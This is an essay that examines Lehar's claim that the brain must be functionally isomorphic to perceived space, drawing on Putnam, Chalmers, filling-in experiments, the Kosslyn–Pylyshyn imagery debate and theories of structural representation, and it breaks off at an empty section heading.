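Neuroscientists use "topographic" more loosely than Lehar does, for any orderly map in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places, whether or not the map preserves distances and angles. The standard example is retinotopy, the arrangement of early visual areas according to position on the retina, which Rosenthal and Visetti call topographic in their commentary. Lehar would call this map topological because it is stretched and folded in the cortex. A neuroscientist and a follower of Lehar may therefore disagree about whether the map is topographic while agreeing about where each neuron is and what it responds to.

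Rosenthal and Visetti also write of the brain's "functional topology", which they warn readers not to equate with its topography. The phrase combines two words that Lehar keeps apart. It suits the scrambled board because the wires connect E to A and A to H in the order of positions 1, 2 and 3, wherever the slots are. In this sense the board has kept the topology of the scene's rows, though in Lehar's sense it has lost it, because he looks for neighbours in the physical medium and not in the pattern of connections. Köhler's "functional order" among brain processes is closer to Rosenthal and Visetti's usage.

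"Functional isomorphism" has a separate and better-known meaning in the philosophy of mind, which comes from Hilary Putnam's essay *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975). Murphy (2025), in *Putnam's Immaterial Brains and Material Souls*, quotes the definition that two systems are functionally isomorphic if an isomorphism "makes both of them models for the same psychological theory". Putnam's example is an electronic computer and a computer made of cogs and wheels. They are functionally isomorphic despite their different materials because each state of one has a counterpart in the other, and if state A leads to state B in the electronic computer, A's counterpart leads to B's counterpart in the mechanical one.

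The mathematics is nearly the same as for the scrambled board. If f pairs the states of the two computers, and N and M take the first and second computer to their next states, then f(N(s)) = M(f(s)). But Lehar compares a representation with the thing it represents, whereas Putnam compares two whole systems, neither of which has to represent the other.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, compares systems in more detail. He describes a system's functional organisation by listing its abstract components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on the system's inputs. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states at the time. He requires corresponding states because otherwise a person's sleeping twin might count as that person's functional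 isomorph. Mogensen uses the term in the same way in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*.

A system can meet either standard without meeting the other. Two copies of the depth-plane model with the same wiring and in the same state are functional isomorphs by Chalmers's definition, but neither is isomorphic with a human percept of the block. Conversely, the faithful and scrambled grids could both perform the same shifts correctly, one through direct wires between slots and the other through a central processor that reads and rewrites every slot. Both would be functionally isomorphic with the scene in Lehar's sense, but they would not be functional isomorphs of each other at a fine grain, because they have different components in different causal relations.

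Both uses appear in debates about consciousness, so they are easy to confuse. Chalmers argues that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has the same experiences as the original, so a silicon copy of a person's brain would see the block just as that person does. Someone could accept this and still deny that either the brain or the silicon contains anything isomorphic to the block as it looks, in any of Lehar's senses.

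## Lehar's argument that functional isomorphism is required

Lehar thinks that anyone who takes the mind to be physical has to accept that the brain contains something isomorphic to the world as it looks. He gives his reasons in several parts of his 2003 article, and together they form an argument with four premises:

1. A visual experience is a state of the brain.
2. A brain state carries at least as much information as the experience does.
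3. Visual experience is volumetric, and the objects in it stay intact as they turn, move and change apparent size.
4. Introspection cannot reveal how the brain state is laid out physically.

Lehar concludes that the brain must have a value for every point in perceived space, and operations that match the movements of perceived objects. He thinks an orderly layout matters only for efficiency.

Lehar's conclusion requires both matching operations and a value at every point. He treats the two requirements as inseparable, but the best objections in the commentaries published with his article count against only the second.

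### Experience inside the head

Lehar argues that experience is a brain state by ruling out the alternatives. Light from a page stops at the retina, and only nerve signals continue into the brain, so a person can't experience the page directly. He compares the brain to a computer whose software can use the number that a sensor writes into memory but has no access to the quantity that the sensor measures. If experience were neither in the world nor in the brain, it would have to be somewhere that no instrument could detect, which he considers a religious hypothesis. Dreams are his best evidence, because the dreamer seems to be in a surrounding world even though their eyes are closed.

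On this view, the sky that a person sees is inside the brain, so the person's real skull lies beyond that sky in every direction. Lehar accepts this strange consequence. Velmans (2003), in *Is the world in the brain, or the brain in the world?*, called it absurd and suggested that experience is more like a hologram. A holographic plate contains only a pattern of fine lines, but a viewer in the right place sees a solid image in front of it. Velmans argued that a cat someone sees likewise depends on processes in the brain but is out in the room. Lehar answered that a plate produces an image only when a beam of light passes through it and forms a real pattern in space, so the brain would also need something to form such a pattern.

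Lehar is right that an incredible claim can be true, but his claim that the skull lies beyond the perceived sky requires more than the functional isomorphism he argues for. He concedes that the claim holds only in a topological sense. Functional isomorphism allows the voxels to be scrambled, and then the claim doesn't hold even in that sense, because the elements for the sky could be in the middle of the brain, surrounded by the elements for the person's own hands.

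The rest of the argument assumes only that two different experiences never occur with the same brain state, not that experience is inside the skull or even that mind and brain are strictly identical. Velmans could presumably accept this assumption, since he too thinks that the seen cat has a neural representation.

### How much a brain state must carry

If no two experiences share a brain state, there must be at least as many brain states as experiences. This part of the premise about information, which Lehar takes from Müller, is sound. For example, the nine-position slice of the block scene has 512 on-off patterns, so a brain that can experience all of them needs at least 512 states.

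It doesn't need nine elements, though, since a single neuron with 512 distinguishable levels of activity would be enough. McLoughlin (2003), in *Bursting the bubble*, suggested a more practical alternative. A computer could keep track of its surroundings by storing a token for each object and its coordinates, with no entries for empty space. In the slice, the block at positions 4 and 7 would be listed as "block, two units tall, nearest column". When the block slides back, "nearest" changes to "middle". Updating the list gives the same result as making a new list after the move, so the list meets the functional standard for sliding even though nothing in it represents the air at position 5.

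Lehar replied that if the brain used such a code, experience would contain more information than the brain "explicitly" expressed. The reply depends on the word "explicitly", because he takes his notion of information from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, which measures how many alternatives a message distinguishes, whatever its format. By that measure, two codes carry the same information if each can be worked out from the other. To rule out the list, Lehar must also assume that whatever is explicit in experience is explicit in the brain, which is close to what he set out to prove.

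Lehar (1998) also made the point in terms of dimensions, maintaining in *Gestalt isomorphism and the primacy of the subjective perceptual experience* that a brain state can't have fewer dimensions than the percept. The single neuron looks like a counterexample, since one number encodes the whole slice. He could exclude it by adding that slight changes in experience must go with slight changes in the brain state, which is in the spirit of Müller's axiom about similarity. Suppose each of the nine positions can have any brightness from black to white. By a theorem, no continuous one-to-one code can represent these nine brightnesses with eight or fewer numbers. The brain state would then need at least nine dimensions, but each dimension still wouldn't have to correspond to one position.

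### Filling in or ignoring a gap

Experiments can partly answer whether the brain codes every point of a surface. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but people don't see a hole there. *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* (Weil and Rees, 2011) describes how a patch away from the centre of gaze also tends to fade if the eyes stay still. The surrounding colour or texture then seems to cover where the patch was.

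The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the brain doesn't have to paint anything into such a gap. It could record the edges of a surface and a single label for its colour, and ignore the absence of information in between. Luiz Pessoa, Evan Thompson and Alva Noë were more cautious in 1998. They accepted that some neural activity accompanies filling-in, but held that a point-by-point match with experience is an empirical matter, not a logical necessity. Lehar objected that an experience richer than its brain state would need something nonphysical to hold the excess.

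Pessoa and colleagues are right about the logic. A uniform red sheet 100 points wide and 100 points high has 10,000 coloured points, but they all have the same value. A code with the outline and the word "red" therefore distinguishes it from every other uniform sheet, and there is no further information to store. Lehar can insist that people experience all 10,000 points at once, but experiments have to determine whether the brain also codes all of them.

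*Perceptual filling-in* contrasts researchers' two main hypotheses, symbolic tagging and active interpolation. According to the symbolic hypothesis, early visual areas signal only edges and contrasts, and higher areas tag the surface with a colour. According to the active interpolation hypothesis, also called isomorphic, neurons in an early map of the visual field become active at the positions of the filled-in surface, much as if the colour were really there.

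Some evidence suggests that filling-in is an active process. Ramachandran and Gregory (1991), in *Perceptual filling in of artificially induced scotomas in human vision*, showed people a grey square on a background of twinkling noise with the same average brightness. After the viewers looked steadily to one side of the square for 10 seconds, it vanished and the noise covered its place. Colour and texture could fill in separately, which suggests separate mechanisms. In 1995, Peter De Weerd and colleagues found that neurons outside the primary visual cortex of monkeys gradually became more active over about the same time as texture takes to fill in. Meng, Remus and Tong (2005), in *Filling-in of visual phantoms in the human brain*, scanned the brains of people who saw a moving grating continue faintly across a blank gap. Activity increased in the parts of the early visual areas that represent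 the gap.

Evidence from colour is less favourable to the isomorphic hypothesis. If a small green spot lies inside a yellow disc and its edge stays perfectly still on the retina, the green soon disappears and the whole disc looks yellow. Howard Friedman and colleagues had shown from behaviour that monkeys also experience colour filling-in. In *Searching for the neural mechanisms of color filling-in*, von der Heydt, Friedman and Zhou (2003) recorded from colour-selective neurons in monkeys to look for its basis. According to *Inattentive Perception, Time, and the Incomprehensibility of Consciousness*, the neurons continued to respond to green in such cases, although more weakly than at the borders.

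If those neurons matched experience point by point, they should have switched from signalling green to signalling yellow. The result therefore counts against the isomorphic hypothesis for these cells, though a later area could still represent a yellow disc point by point. It also doesn't fit the simplest symbolic hypothesis, under which early neurons signal only edges and would have been silent in the middle of the spot.

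Recordings at the blind spot are also mixed. In 2000, Hidehiko Komatsu and colleagues reported that some neurons in the part of the primary visual cortex that represents the blind spot become active during filling-in. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that early visual areas signal only contrast. But the active neurons were in the deep layers of the cortex, and their responses differed in several ways from those expected of an array of cells that each cover one small point of the surface.

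More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Coding strategy for surface luminance switches in the primary visual cortex* (2022) compared responses to the inside and the edge of a square in awake monkeys. The response to the inside grew relative to the response to the edge between the first 100 milliseconds and the period from 120 to 180 milliseconds, as one would expect if a signal spread inwards. But the growth also occurred in the layer that receives input from the eyes, which has few of the connections that could carry such a signal. *Hierarchical brain dynamics supporting visual perceptual transitions* (2026) studied the fading of a boundary before filling-in in people, and found that a weakening of inhibition relative to excitation fits the data better than a decay in the excitation that the stimulus evokes.

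On balance, the evidence favours an active process in early visual areas over the brain ignoring a gap, but it doesn't establish the full set of point-by-point values that Lehar wants. Whether Lehar is right also depends on which neural activity should match the percept. Vernazzani describes a dispute in which Noë and Thompson denied that the receptive fields of single neurons could match an experience, because experience is holistic and presents a world. The philosopher Jean Petitot replied that they should have considered the pattern across large populations of neurons.

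These experiments also look for activity at particular places in a map on the cortex, but Lehar says that such a map isn't strictly required. A brain with scrambled voxels could give every point of a filled-in surface its own value and still fail the brain-scan test, because the active neurons would be scattered across the cortex.

### What people see

Lehar infers how much the brain must represent from how the world looks to him, and several commentators doubted his description. McLoughlin agreed that his own surroundings seem solid and equally detailed in every direction. But he pointed out that people are surprised to learn that only the centre of the retina resolves fine detail, and amazed that each eye has a blind spot. He suggested that the brain might need only a rough model of space to guide the eyes, since we can look at whatever we need to see in detail.

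Lloyd (2003), in *Double trouble for Gestalt Bubbles*, reported that he experiences space only very indefinitely outside the focus of his attention. He cited studies of change blindness, in which people overlook large changes in a scene. Hochberg (2003), in *Backdrop, flat, and prop*, described a drawing of a cube that looks stable while a person attends to one part of it. When the person attends to another part, the cube soon begins to reverse in depth, although the whole drawing is still in view. If people saw the whole cube as a single consistent volume, it shouldn't matter which part they attended to.

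Lehar replied that people can easily learn to notice their poor peripheral vision, so they can correct the mistakes of introspection by introspecting further. He also argued that each glimpse seems to belong to a particular place in a larger space, which a series of separate views would not explain. He conceded to Hochberg that perception is "somewhat more fragmented" than his model suggests. He said the visual system aims for a single consistent volume but doesn't always achieve it.

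That concession matters because he also says that the brain must encode exactly as much detail as people observe in experience. If it is unclear how much detail people observe, nobody can say how many values the brain needs. The premise is safer if limited to the claim that perceived objects stay intact when they move, which none of these three critics disputes.

Even so, seeing an object move doesn't by itself show that the brain has an operation that moves it. A film can show a block sliding smoothly backwards even though the camera recorded each frame separately. A brain could likewise encode the scene afresh at every moment from whatever reaches the eyes. Dreams are again Lehar's best reply. *Consciousness as phenomenal ether?* (Revonsuo, 2003) emphasised that the dreaming brain is cut off from its surroundings but still simulates a world that changes over time. If a dreamed object turns,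 the brain must get from one state to the next without new light from the object. This supports the claim that the brain has operations matching the changes it represents, at least for changes that people can dream or imagine, but it doesn't require a separate value for every point.

### Hot coffee and the colour solid

Lloyd accepted that experience must be functionally isomorphic to the brain process behind it, but denied that this implies an explicit three-dimensional replica. He wrote that the coffee beside him was hot and brown, but it doesn't follow that his brain state was hot or brown. More generally, a representation need not have the properties it represents, just as the word "red" can be printed in black ink.

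Lloyd tested Lehar's reasoning by substitution. Lehar had written that because the world appears as a "volumetric spatial structure", there must be a spatial representation in the brain. Replacing "spatial" with "coloured" would prove by the same reasoning that there is a coloured representation in the brain. Lehar had also appealed to the way perceived objects remain invariant under rotation, translation and scaling. Lloyd replaced these with hue, saturation and brightness. Colours form a three-dimensional structure along these dimensions, the colour solid, but nobody concludes that there is a colour solid in the head.

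Lehar called this "a very clever argument by analogy" but said the cases differ. A person sees only one colour at any one point, and three numbers specify it, like the brightnesses of the red, green and blue dots on a television screen. The colour solid is only the range of values that those numbers could have. But a person sees many points of a surface at once, each with its own colour. A surface of 100 by 100 points can therefore require 30,000 numbers, three for each point.

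This explains why seeing a scene takes more information than seeing one colour, but it doesn't show that the brain must store the information point by point. Another of Lloyd's examples, virtual worlds on the web, illustrates this. Their files are written in a code such as VRML, which can describe a room as a list of shapes, sizes and positions. Like McLoughlin's list of tokens, the file describes the whole room without an entry for each point of air in it, and a program can still use it to turn and move the objects correctly.

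Lehar's main answer to such examples is that a stored description is not yet an image. He says that a videotape represents a scene only because machines can read it and sweep out a picture on a screen, and that if the brain had only the equivalent of the tape, the picture people experience would exist nowhere. But in the same article he denies that an internal picture would need a little person to look at it, because information in the brain only has to be available to other internal processes. That is a good answer, but it applies equally to a description. The processes that guide a hand or recognise a face don't need a picture if they can get what they need from the description.

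### Similar things, similar states

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed the main alternative to Lehar's view in 1970. They thought that similar objects must have similar brain states, but that the brain state for a square doesn't have to be square or resemble a square in any other way. Vernazzani quotes their description of this second-order isomorphism as a match between "the relation among alternative external objects" and the relations among their internal representations.

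In its simplest form, let d(i, j) be the dissimilarity of two objects and D(i, j) the dissimilarity of their brain states. Second-order isomorphism then requires that, for any two pairs of objects,

D(i, j) > D(k, l) if and only if d(i, j) > d(k, l).

A square is more like a slightly elongated rectangle than like a star, so the internal state that represents the square must be more like the one for the rectangle than the one for the star. In one experiment, people judged how similar US states were in shape, once from the names alone and once from drawings of the outlines. The two sets of judgements largely agreed. This suggests that the remembered shapes have the same similarities to one another as the real ones, but it doesn't show what any of the memories is like in itself.

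This standard is independent of the functional one, because the circle of months can meet it without any operation, while the binary code for the months has the operation but doesn't meet this standard.

Shepard and Chipman supported their view with the example of learning the word "square". Other people teach the word by referring to public objects, so the learner needs only an internal event that occurs regularly when squares are present. Lehar objected that this confuses recognition with perception. Someone who sees a square sees a filled area with four sides, and an explanation of how the person comes to say "square" leaves that out. He also accused them of assuming that the squares people see are the external objects themselves.

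His objection to the example is fair, but second-order isomorphism doesn't depend on words. One can treat the points of a single square as the objects and ask whether the states for neighbouring points are more similar than the states for distant ones. Lehar himself proposes nearly the same experiment, asking people which points on a surface look nearer to each other, though he thinks the result is too obvious to need testing. But such answers could only establish a match between two sets of relations.

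Lehar also endorses the psychologist Stephen Palmer's view that people can communicate only the relations among their experiences, such as that orange is closer to red than to green. He adds that the brain can't store all the relations among colours as a list, because there are far too many. Just a hundred colours form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. This is a good reason to expect the brain to work out the relations from a compact structure. But like the argument for an orderly layout, this one is about efficiency, and a compact structure could take many forms.

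### Would a brain that used waves see waves?

Shepard made two more suggestions in 1981. The first was that a brain state might fit an object as a lock fits a key, without resembling it. Lehar replied that the real square would then have to be complementary to the square people see, which he thought absurd. Shepard's second suggestion was that the brain state might be a Fourier transform of the object. Lehar's objection, that the world would then look like a Fourier transform, is also about how things appear.

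For example, two lamps might stand side by side, with a brightness of 7 on the left and 3 on the right. The Fourier transform of these two values consists of their sum, 10, and their difference, 4. If someone swaps the lamps, the sum remains 10 and the difference becomes −4, so the swap corresponds to reversing the sign of the difference. A process can recover the left lamp's brightness by calculating (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. According to Lehar, a brain with this code would see whatever a 10 and a 4 look like instead of two lamps.

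Suppose a brain stores the two brightnesses separately but in the wrong places, with the 3 on the left and the 7 on the right. If things look the way their code looks, the lamps should appear in reverse order. Lehar can't accept that, because he counts scrambled voxels as functionally isomorphic with an experience of an intact block. The principle he uses against Shepard would therefore also refute his own example.

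He could reply that the scrambled code still has a separate number for each lamp. Changing the 7 to an 8 in the scrambled code affects only one lamp, whereas changing the sum from 10 to 12 makes both lamps brighter by 1. But this difference concerns what happens when someone alters or damages the code, and it doesn't explain why the owner would notice a Fourier transform but not a scrambled layout.

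Lehar's premise about introspection further weakens his argument. He compares introspection to software, which can read the data in a memory card but can't detect how the chips are arranged. For the same reason, software may be unable to detect whether the card stores two brightnesses or their sum and difference, as long as every request for a brightness returns the right number. If introspection can't reveal the layout of the brain's code, it may not reveal the type of code either, and Lehar would then have no basis in experience for requiring one number per point.

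His argument supports only a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. The brain must have different states for different experiences, and insofar as it can change a perceived or imagined scene without new input, the changes in its state must match the changes in the scene. This requirement is easy to meet, because any one-to-one code allows some rule that satisfies it. The claim about layout still holds, because premises that can't establish the type of code can't establish where the neurons are either.

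### Behaviour in place of experience

McLoughlin asked about his imagined machine with its list of objects, "Who is to say what the subjective experience of the computer might be?" The same question applies to trained neural networks. Lehar wouldn't necessarily deny that they have experiences, since he thinks all matter has some primitive form of consciousness. But this gives us no way to find out whether a network that answers questions about months has an experience with the structure of a year. Unless we know what the network experiences, we can't infer from Lehar's premises what it must contain.

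Part of the argument still works if behaviour replaces experience. If a network's answer depends on the input only through a certain layer, then inputs that lead to different answers must produce different activations in that layer. This is as certain as the modest version of the premise about information, and it constrains the type of code just as little. The premise about introspection is not needed, because researchers can read every activation and weight directly. They do need to replace the premise about intact objects with a regularity in the network's behaviour, such as correctly naming the month that comes k months after any given month.

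A lookup table can sometimes produce that regularity. Twelve months and steps from 0 to 11 give 144 possible questions, and a table with 144 entries can answer them all. Similarly, a table with 512 entries can give the result of pushing the block back in every possible state of the nine-position slice. Neither table contains an operation that moves through the year or through space. Each entry is a stored answer, and changing the one for August would not affect the one for September.

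Lookup tables become impossible for larger problems. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 3,011 digits, so a network that could correctly shift any such image couldn't be looking up whole images. Success on many questions that were absent from the training data is therefore evidence against a simple table, but it doesn't show which operation the network uses instead. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, which finds the later month by ordinary addition, can give the same answer as a network that moves a state around a circle.

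## Whether functional isomorphism says too little

Any one-to-one code satisfies f(T(x)) = S(f(x)) for some rule S, because S can decode the state, apply T and encode the result. Requiring only that such a rule exists is therefore a very weak condition for functional isomorphism. Psychologists argued about a version of this problem for decades in the debate over mental imagery.

### An array that works like a space

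The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn held that mental images are "depictive", meaning that an image represents an object as a pattern of points in a space, and that the spatial relations among the points correspond to those among the object's parts. He didn't require this space to be physical. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, quotes his comparison with an array in a computer. The array's cells can be anywhere in memory, and they count as close together or far apart only because of how the program reads and processes them. Kosslyn's "functional space" is therefore much like Lehar's scrambled board, and it also represents the empty space around an object. Kosslyn added that a depictive image of a shape must give it a size and an orientation, which a description can leave out.

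Pylyshyn objected that nothing about an array makes two of its cells neighbours. A program can go from cell (1, 1) to cell (1, 3) without reading (1, 2). A modeller can add a rule that it must visit (1, 2) on the way, but the same rule could apply to a list of sentences, so that a program going from the sentence about the church to the sentence about the beach had to pass through every sentence between them. In both cases the delay would come from the rule, so the array would not explain it. A physical surface needs no such rule, because covering twice the distance at the same speed takes twice as long. He concluded that a functional space is either a model of real space or a metaphor.

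Pylyshyn's argument overlooks systems whose connections enforce the rule. The wires on the scrambled board, for example, carry contents from position 1 to position 3 only through position 2. Anatomical evidence could refute the claim that a brain has such wires. Still, he is right that calling something an array doesn't give it those wires. A theorist has to specify the connections and find evidence for them.

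### Scanning a remembered map

The best-known evidence for distances in mental images comes from an experiment that Kosslyn and colleagues published in 1978. People memorised a map with landmarks such as a church, a tree and a beach. They then imagined the map, focused on one landmark, heard the name of another and pressed a button as soon as they could "see" it in their image. The farther apart the two landmarks were on the map, the longer people took. Most researchers inferred that the image itself has distances, and doesn't merely describe them as a sentence could.

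Pylyshyn suspected that people were simulating what they know about looking at real maps. He compared them to a sealed box that emits long and short pulses in a regular pattern. The pulses are English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". Examining the wiring would not explain the pattern, and the same box would produce a different one if English spelling were different. To detect such cases, he proposed changing what people believe about the situation or the task. If the results change to fit the new beliefs, they probably reflect knowledge rather than the mind's fixed machinery.

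He and Liam Bannon tried this with a real map that had a light at each landmark. Whenever people turned on one light, another went out. They then imagined the map and pressed a button each time they could "see" a lit place. The time between presses was unrelated to the distance between the lights. In another of his experiments, people focused on one place in the imagined map and then gave the compass direction from a second place back to the first. Distance again made no difference, although people had to consider the second place to answer.

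These results are good evidence that people don't have to cross an imagined space to get from one part of it to another. Kosslyn answered that nobody had claimed they always do. That is fair, but if scanning is optional, the delay in his own experiment may only show how people chose to do the task. The compass task still depends on getting the spatial relations right, since someone who remembered the church in the wrong place would give wrong directions. So it doesn't count against spatial correspondence as such, but a list of coordinates could store those relations as well as an image could.

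Mental rotation is harder to explain by what people know. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same three-dimensional figure. The time people took increased in proportion to the angle between the figures. Pylyshyn accepts that this effect probably doesn't depend on beliefs. But in his own studies the apparent speed of rotation varied with the complexity of the figure and of the comparison, which is hard to explain if a rigid image simply turns. He thinks that, at most, the mind produces a representation of the figure at a slightly different angle and then repeats the step. He concludes that mental rotation is no evidence about the format of images. Yet an operation on internal states that corresponds to a rotation is exactly what functional isomorphism requires, whatever the format.

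Kosslyn defended his view mainly by pointing to the retinotopic maps in the visual cortex. He argued that the mapped areas become active when people visualise shapes, that disrupting these areas impairs imagery, and that they literally use space to represent space. If so, images have a physical medium, but Kosslyn then no longer relies on a merely functional space. Pylyshyn argued that the brain findings, even if all correct, wouldn't show that images are spatial displays. A physical map also wouldn't explain the scanning delay by itself, because distance across the cortex can cause a delay only if some process has to cover that distance.

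### Any structure on any set

The worry applies beyond imagery. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that perceptions correspond in structure to the external world, and that its structure is all we can know about it. The mathematician Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that any collection of things can have any given structure, provided it has the right number of members. Unless we restrict which relations count, knowing the world's structure means knowing only how many things there are.

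The reply works because mathematicians define a relation as any set of ordered pairs, whether or not the set corresponds to anything physical.

For example, suppose a unit in a network has an activation of 0.1 for spring, 0.9 for summer, 0.2 for autumn and 0.8 for winter. We can define the relation "is followed by" as the pairs (0.1, 0.9), (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.1). Under this relation, the four numbers are isomorphic to the cycle of the seasons. We can do the same with four coins in a pocket by pairing each coin with a season. The 24 possible pairings give six different cycles. The same coins can also form a ranking, two groups of two, or any other structure with exactly four members.

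An operation is just as easy to write down. "Next season" maps 0.1 to 0.9, 0.9 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.8, and 0.8 back to 0.1. This table satisfies the equation for functional isomorphism, but the network may contain nothing that carries out the operation.

In 1988 Putnam argued that every physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer. As Isaac describes the argument, Putnam divides the system's continuous behaviour into separate states after the fact and labels them to match the automaton's. In the same way, someone could match a cooling cup of coffee to the four seasons by labelling its first minute spring, its second summer, and so on. A recent theorem raises a similar problem for trained networks, because it implies that sufficiently flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm.

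### Restricting the relations

An obvious fix is to count only relations that exist independently of the person looking for a match. Isaac finds versions of this idea in Russell, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis. Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that the objection had force, and suggested that people can perceive some relations directly. Carnap appealed to "natural" relations that people can experience. Lewis later held that some relations are more natural than others, and that only these can determine what a theory is about. Isaac notes that such replies give up the claim that people know only structure, because people must also know which relations have that structure.

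The repair helps, but not enough. Closeness is a natural relation among activations, and we can count two activations as close if they differ by less than 0.5. In the example, 0.1 is then close to 0.2, and 0.8 to 0.9, which pairs spring with autumn and summer with winter. These seasons aren't adjacent in the year, so the claim of a match fails, which it couldn't do before the repair. But differing by more than 0.5 is just as natural a relation, and it holds for exactly the four pairs of adjacent seasons. Anyone who can choose between these two relations after seeing the activations will still find a match.

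A natural relation may also have no effect on what the brain does. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their order from lighter to darker might happen to match some order in the person's surroundings. Relative colour is a real physical relation, but it doesn't represent the surroundings, because no process in the brain responds to it.

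### Relations that do some work

Philosophers who base representation on structure now generally require the system to exploit the match, meaning that the system succeeds at some task because of the match. In 1990 the psychologist C. R. Gallistel called such matches "functioning isomorphisms" and described them as rich or impoverished according to the operations that the brain performs on its internal states. The numbers on players' shirts are an impoverished case, because one can only check whether two are the same. An animal that combines signals about its direction and movement to find its way has a much richer isomorphism.

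In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga applies a test that he credits to Shea and to Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski. The test is to vary how closely the internal relations match the external ones. If the system's success rises and falls with the match, that is evidence that the system exploits the match.

Suppose the scrambled board is used to predict where a block will be after a push. Rerouting the wire from slot A to G instead of H makes the predictions worse, because the contents of position 2 turn up at position 8 instead of position 3. Rearranging the slots with the wires still attached doesn't affect the predictions. The board therefore exploits a match between the scene and its connections, but not its layout. Artiga makes the same point about the orderly map in the primary visual cortex. If the map's only purpose is to save energy on wiring, moving some cells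 without changing their connections or responses would not make vision worse.

Artiga distinguishes five things that exploiting a match could mean. Each row of the table adds a condition to the one above.

| What the system must do | An example that qualifies |
|---|---|
| Succeed because its individual states match the right conditions | A cricket's cell that detects the ultrasound of bats |
| Succeed because relations among its states match relations in the world | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
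| Contain a component that responds to the internal relation | Neurons that fire in step when they respond to the same object |
| Perform varied mathematical operations on its states | An animal that compares its view with a stored snapshot to find food |
| Do this offline, without current input driving the process | A rat that plans a route using its place cells |

The cricket's cell fires about 50 times faster when it detects a bat than when it doesn't. If a drug raised the ratio to 100 but left the cell just as reliable, the cricket would escape as often as before. The cricket uses the two states but not the relation between them. For bees, however, the relation matters. Suppose a child paints every flower in a garden pink and the bees learn to link pink with nectar. The link will stop helping them when the paint comes off, because nothing about pink flowers makes them likely to contain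 nectar.

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, though the cells aren't arranged as a map on the tissue, except perhaps in small patches. Before a run, the cells for places along the route can fire in the order the rat will reach those places. If rats choose a route by finding the shortest such sequence, as Artiga supposes for the sake of argument, they are using a match between relations among cells and distances between places.

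Artiga doubts that any of these definitions picks out a distinctive kind of representation. The loose definitions cover even simple detectors, and the strict ones add features that could explain why something is a representation without appealing to structure. For example, a rat that can plan about places it isn't in seems to represent them, whatever form its internal states take. The added features also needn't occur together.

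He makes a good case against defining representation by structure, but it doesn't revive Newman's objection. The condition that bees meet and crickets don't is enough to make an isomorphism claim informative, because an experiment can show that changing a particular relation makes no difference. A claim of functional isomorphism is almost uninformative if S is a table that somebody could write down, but it becomes substantial if the system itself has to perform S and its success has to depend on S matching T.

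### Choosing the relation in advance

Isaac thinks Newman and Putnam confuse two levels of isomorphism claims. On the mathematical level, one can prove that two models match. On the theoretical level, the mathematics guides researchers in looking for the parts of the representation and of its target, the relations that matter, and some mechanism that makes the representation match its target. Putnam stipulates a model of a physical system and then treats the model's features as features of the system. Isaac compares this to "proving" that the fractions have the same order as the whole numbers by giving the fractions a new order.

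His example of doing it properly is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's research on cats in the 1950s. They knew that nerve fibres carry a pattern from the retina to the visual cortex, so they expected the cortex to match the visual scene, without knowing which features would match. They showed the cats light spots, dark spots and various images without success. Then somebody pushed a slide too far into the projector, which moved a line across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. The cells were responding to moving edges at particular orientations. Hubel and Wiesel couldn't invent a relation to suit their data, because the cat's wiring had already determined which relations were possible.

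In the example of the seasons, committing to a relation in advance would prevent anyone from switching from "close" to "far". But a match can still occur by luck, especially in a small structure. Suppose that four states lie at the corners of a square in activation space, and a researcher predicts that adjacent corners represent adjacent seasons. Eight of the 24 possible arrangements fit the prediction, so a random arrangement has a one in three chance of fitting. For twelve months around a ring, only 24 of the 479,001,600 arrangements fit, or about one in 20 million. A perfect ring of months is therefore almost never due to luck if the researcher chose the relation beforehand. But the network might still not use the ring, so Isaac's approach needs to be combined with a test of exploitation.

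### Whether anyone has observed one in a brain

Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that no brain recording has yet revealed a structural representation. He adopts a demanding definition from Gładziejewski, under which an internal state must resemble its target in structure, this resemblance must guide action, it must do so even when the target is absent, and the system must be able to detect errors in the representation. Facchin denies that single neurons, neural maps or activation spaces meet all four conditions.

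Facchin's argument is most convincing for single neurons. If one neuron's response resembled a bar in structure, parts of the response would correspond to parts of the bar. But neuroscientists don't say that the first spike in a burst represents the left end of the bar. They usually treat the neuron as a detector. Facchin argues that a detector can't be a structural representation either, because it matches its target in timing, and firing when the target is absent breaks that match.

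Groups of neurons raise a different problem, because one neuron usually responds to many things. Place cells, for example, also respond to odours and touch. Facchin compares this kind of mismatch to a map on which a single dot stands for both Paris and Rome.

By contrast, *Neural Representations Observed* (Piccinini and Thompson, 2018) holds that experimenters routinely observe and manipulate neural representations. *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* (Drayson, 2025) disputes that experiments can establish this independently of theory. *Meaning from matching* (Mamak and Miłkowski, 2025) replies to Facchin that the same neurons can take part in several correspondences, and that a brain can compare these to find inconsistencies. On this view, a cell that responds to both places and odours could belong to two correspondences instead of undermining one.

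The comparison with the dot also assumes that individual neurons must match the features. In a distributed representation, whole patterns of activation can match the features one to one even though the units can't, as in the two-unit code that places the months around a circle. Facchin also rejects activation spaces, but the many responses of single neurons aren't sufficient reason to reject them.

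### A match with the world or with words

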